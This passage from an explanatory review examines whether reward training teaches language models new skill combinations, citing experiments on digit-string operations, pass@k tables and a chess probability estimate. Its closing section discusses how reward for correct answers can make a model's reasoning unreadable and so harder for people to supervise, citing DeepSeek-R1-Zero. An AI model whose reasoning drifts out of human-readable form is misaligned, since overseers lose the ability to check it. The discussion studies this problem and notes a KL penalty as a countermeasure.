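This is strong evidence against the claim that reward training can only make existing complete solutions more common. However, the new shortcuts combined steps that the model had learned by imitation. A comparison method that repeatedly trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at first and then levelled off. It copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so it can discourage a step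 that occurs more often in failures.

A model learned Sun and colleagues' robot puzzles from a starting success rate of zero, which is also evidence against pure sharpening. But in their transfer tests on programs that simulated bouncing balls, skills carried over to harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but much less to problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

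### When can reward training combine skills?

Studies disagree about whether a model must see examples of combined skills before reward training can extend them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems during SFT learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reward training. A model that had seen no two-part examples made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work, in which reward training taught a model to combine skills it already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) agrees with the earlier work and argues that practising solvable sub-tasks can produce chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

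*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that such results differ because the models start in different states. It proposes measuring, before reward training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it carries out each necessary skill when told to. If both measures are high, reward training mainly makes success more reliable. If the model has the skills but rarely combines them, reward training may teach it to combine them, provided some attempts succeed. If the model lacks a skill, it probably needs more examples first.

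Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9, so 48213 becomes 78213. Each problem combined two to four operations, and only a completely correct solution earned a reward. The table shows pass@64 percentages on new problems before and after reward training.

| Examples seen earlier | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
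|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, and 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, and 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, and 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

Models that knew both operations but had never seen them combined started at zero, and two of the three stayed there. Only Gemma improved. According to the training logs, it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reward training, and those rare successes may have been enough to start learning.

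The table also shows that reward training can raise pass@k considerably when it starts low. When pass@64 starts close to 100%, it has little room to rise, and most of the improvement is in pass@1. This may partly explain why Yue and colleagues, who tested capable models on familiar kinds of problems, saw little expansion in the range of problems the models could solve.

Qu's second measurement, a separate test of each skill, was less useful because it can miss a skill that a model has. Models that had seen G only within combinations used it correctly in some complete solutions, but almost always failed when asked to apply G alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that this measurement adds information beyond the rate of complete solutions. The experiments also used only small models and one artificial task. The best-supported part of the framework is therefore the familiar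 claim that a model must succeed often enough for training to find those successes.

### Would random weights reach further?

These studies of language models show that a pretrained model has limits, but none compares it with a model that starts reward training from random weights. Such a model also learns only from its own outputs, which are nearly all noise.

For chess, a rough calculation suggests how unusual a position must be before pretraining makes it harder to find. A uniform generator gives each of the 31 possible tokens a probability of 3.2%. Suppose the pretrained generator gives 90% to each token it expects and 0.1% to each surprising one. It is then less likely than the uniform generator to write a given position only if at least 38 of the position's 77 tokens are surprising. Such positions exist, and pretraining makes them less likely, but they were already out of reach because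 the uniform generator has a chance of only about $10^{-115}$ of writing any particular one.

Starting from random weights may have a real advantage when a mask or a game engine guarantees valid outputs, as in Go, because the learner avoids human habits. Yue and colleagues suggest bringing language models closer to this situation by letting them act in an environment over many turns and learn from its responses. They link this idea to the "era of experience", a phrase from an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Such an environment could supply feedback that human text lacks, but a model with random weights would still need a set of actions simple enough for random attempts to produce useful results.

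### Readable reasoning

Imitating human text also helps people supervise a language model, because a pretrained model writes its reasoning in words they can follow. They can check how it reached an answer and sometimes notice when it is doing something wrong. A reward for correct answers doesn't measure readability, so training on it can make the reasoning harder to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but as Wen, Liu and colleagues recount, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. They argue that reward favours correct reasoning, but correct reasoning can still be unreadable. A model that learned to reason from random weights would be even less likely to use human language, unless its tasks or rewards required it. A KL penalty can slow the drift away from readable text, so a constraint that weakens a Go player may still be worthwhile in a language model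 that people need to supervise.
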